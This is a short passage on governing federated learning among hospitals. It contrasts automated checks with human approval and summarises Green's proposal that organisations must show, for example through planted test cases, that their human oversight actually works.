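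The case for replacing human approval with automated checks is strongest where a rule can define the fault exactly, as with a changed hash, a missing value or an exhausted privacy budget. Letting a person override these checks mainly adds the risk of a mistake. The case is much weaker for decisions about admitting a hospital, judging a new purpose or releasing a model, because these decisions are few and the relevant facts may not appear in any measurement.

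Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to rely on human oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. A federation could apply the same standard to each approval step before training begins, using planted cases to find out what its reviewers catch. If they catch almost nothing, the federation could give them better evidence or automate the step. If neither makes the risk acceptable, the federation should not run the project, even if every hospital is willing to sign.
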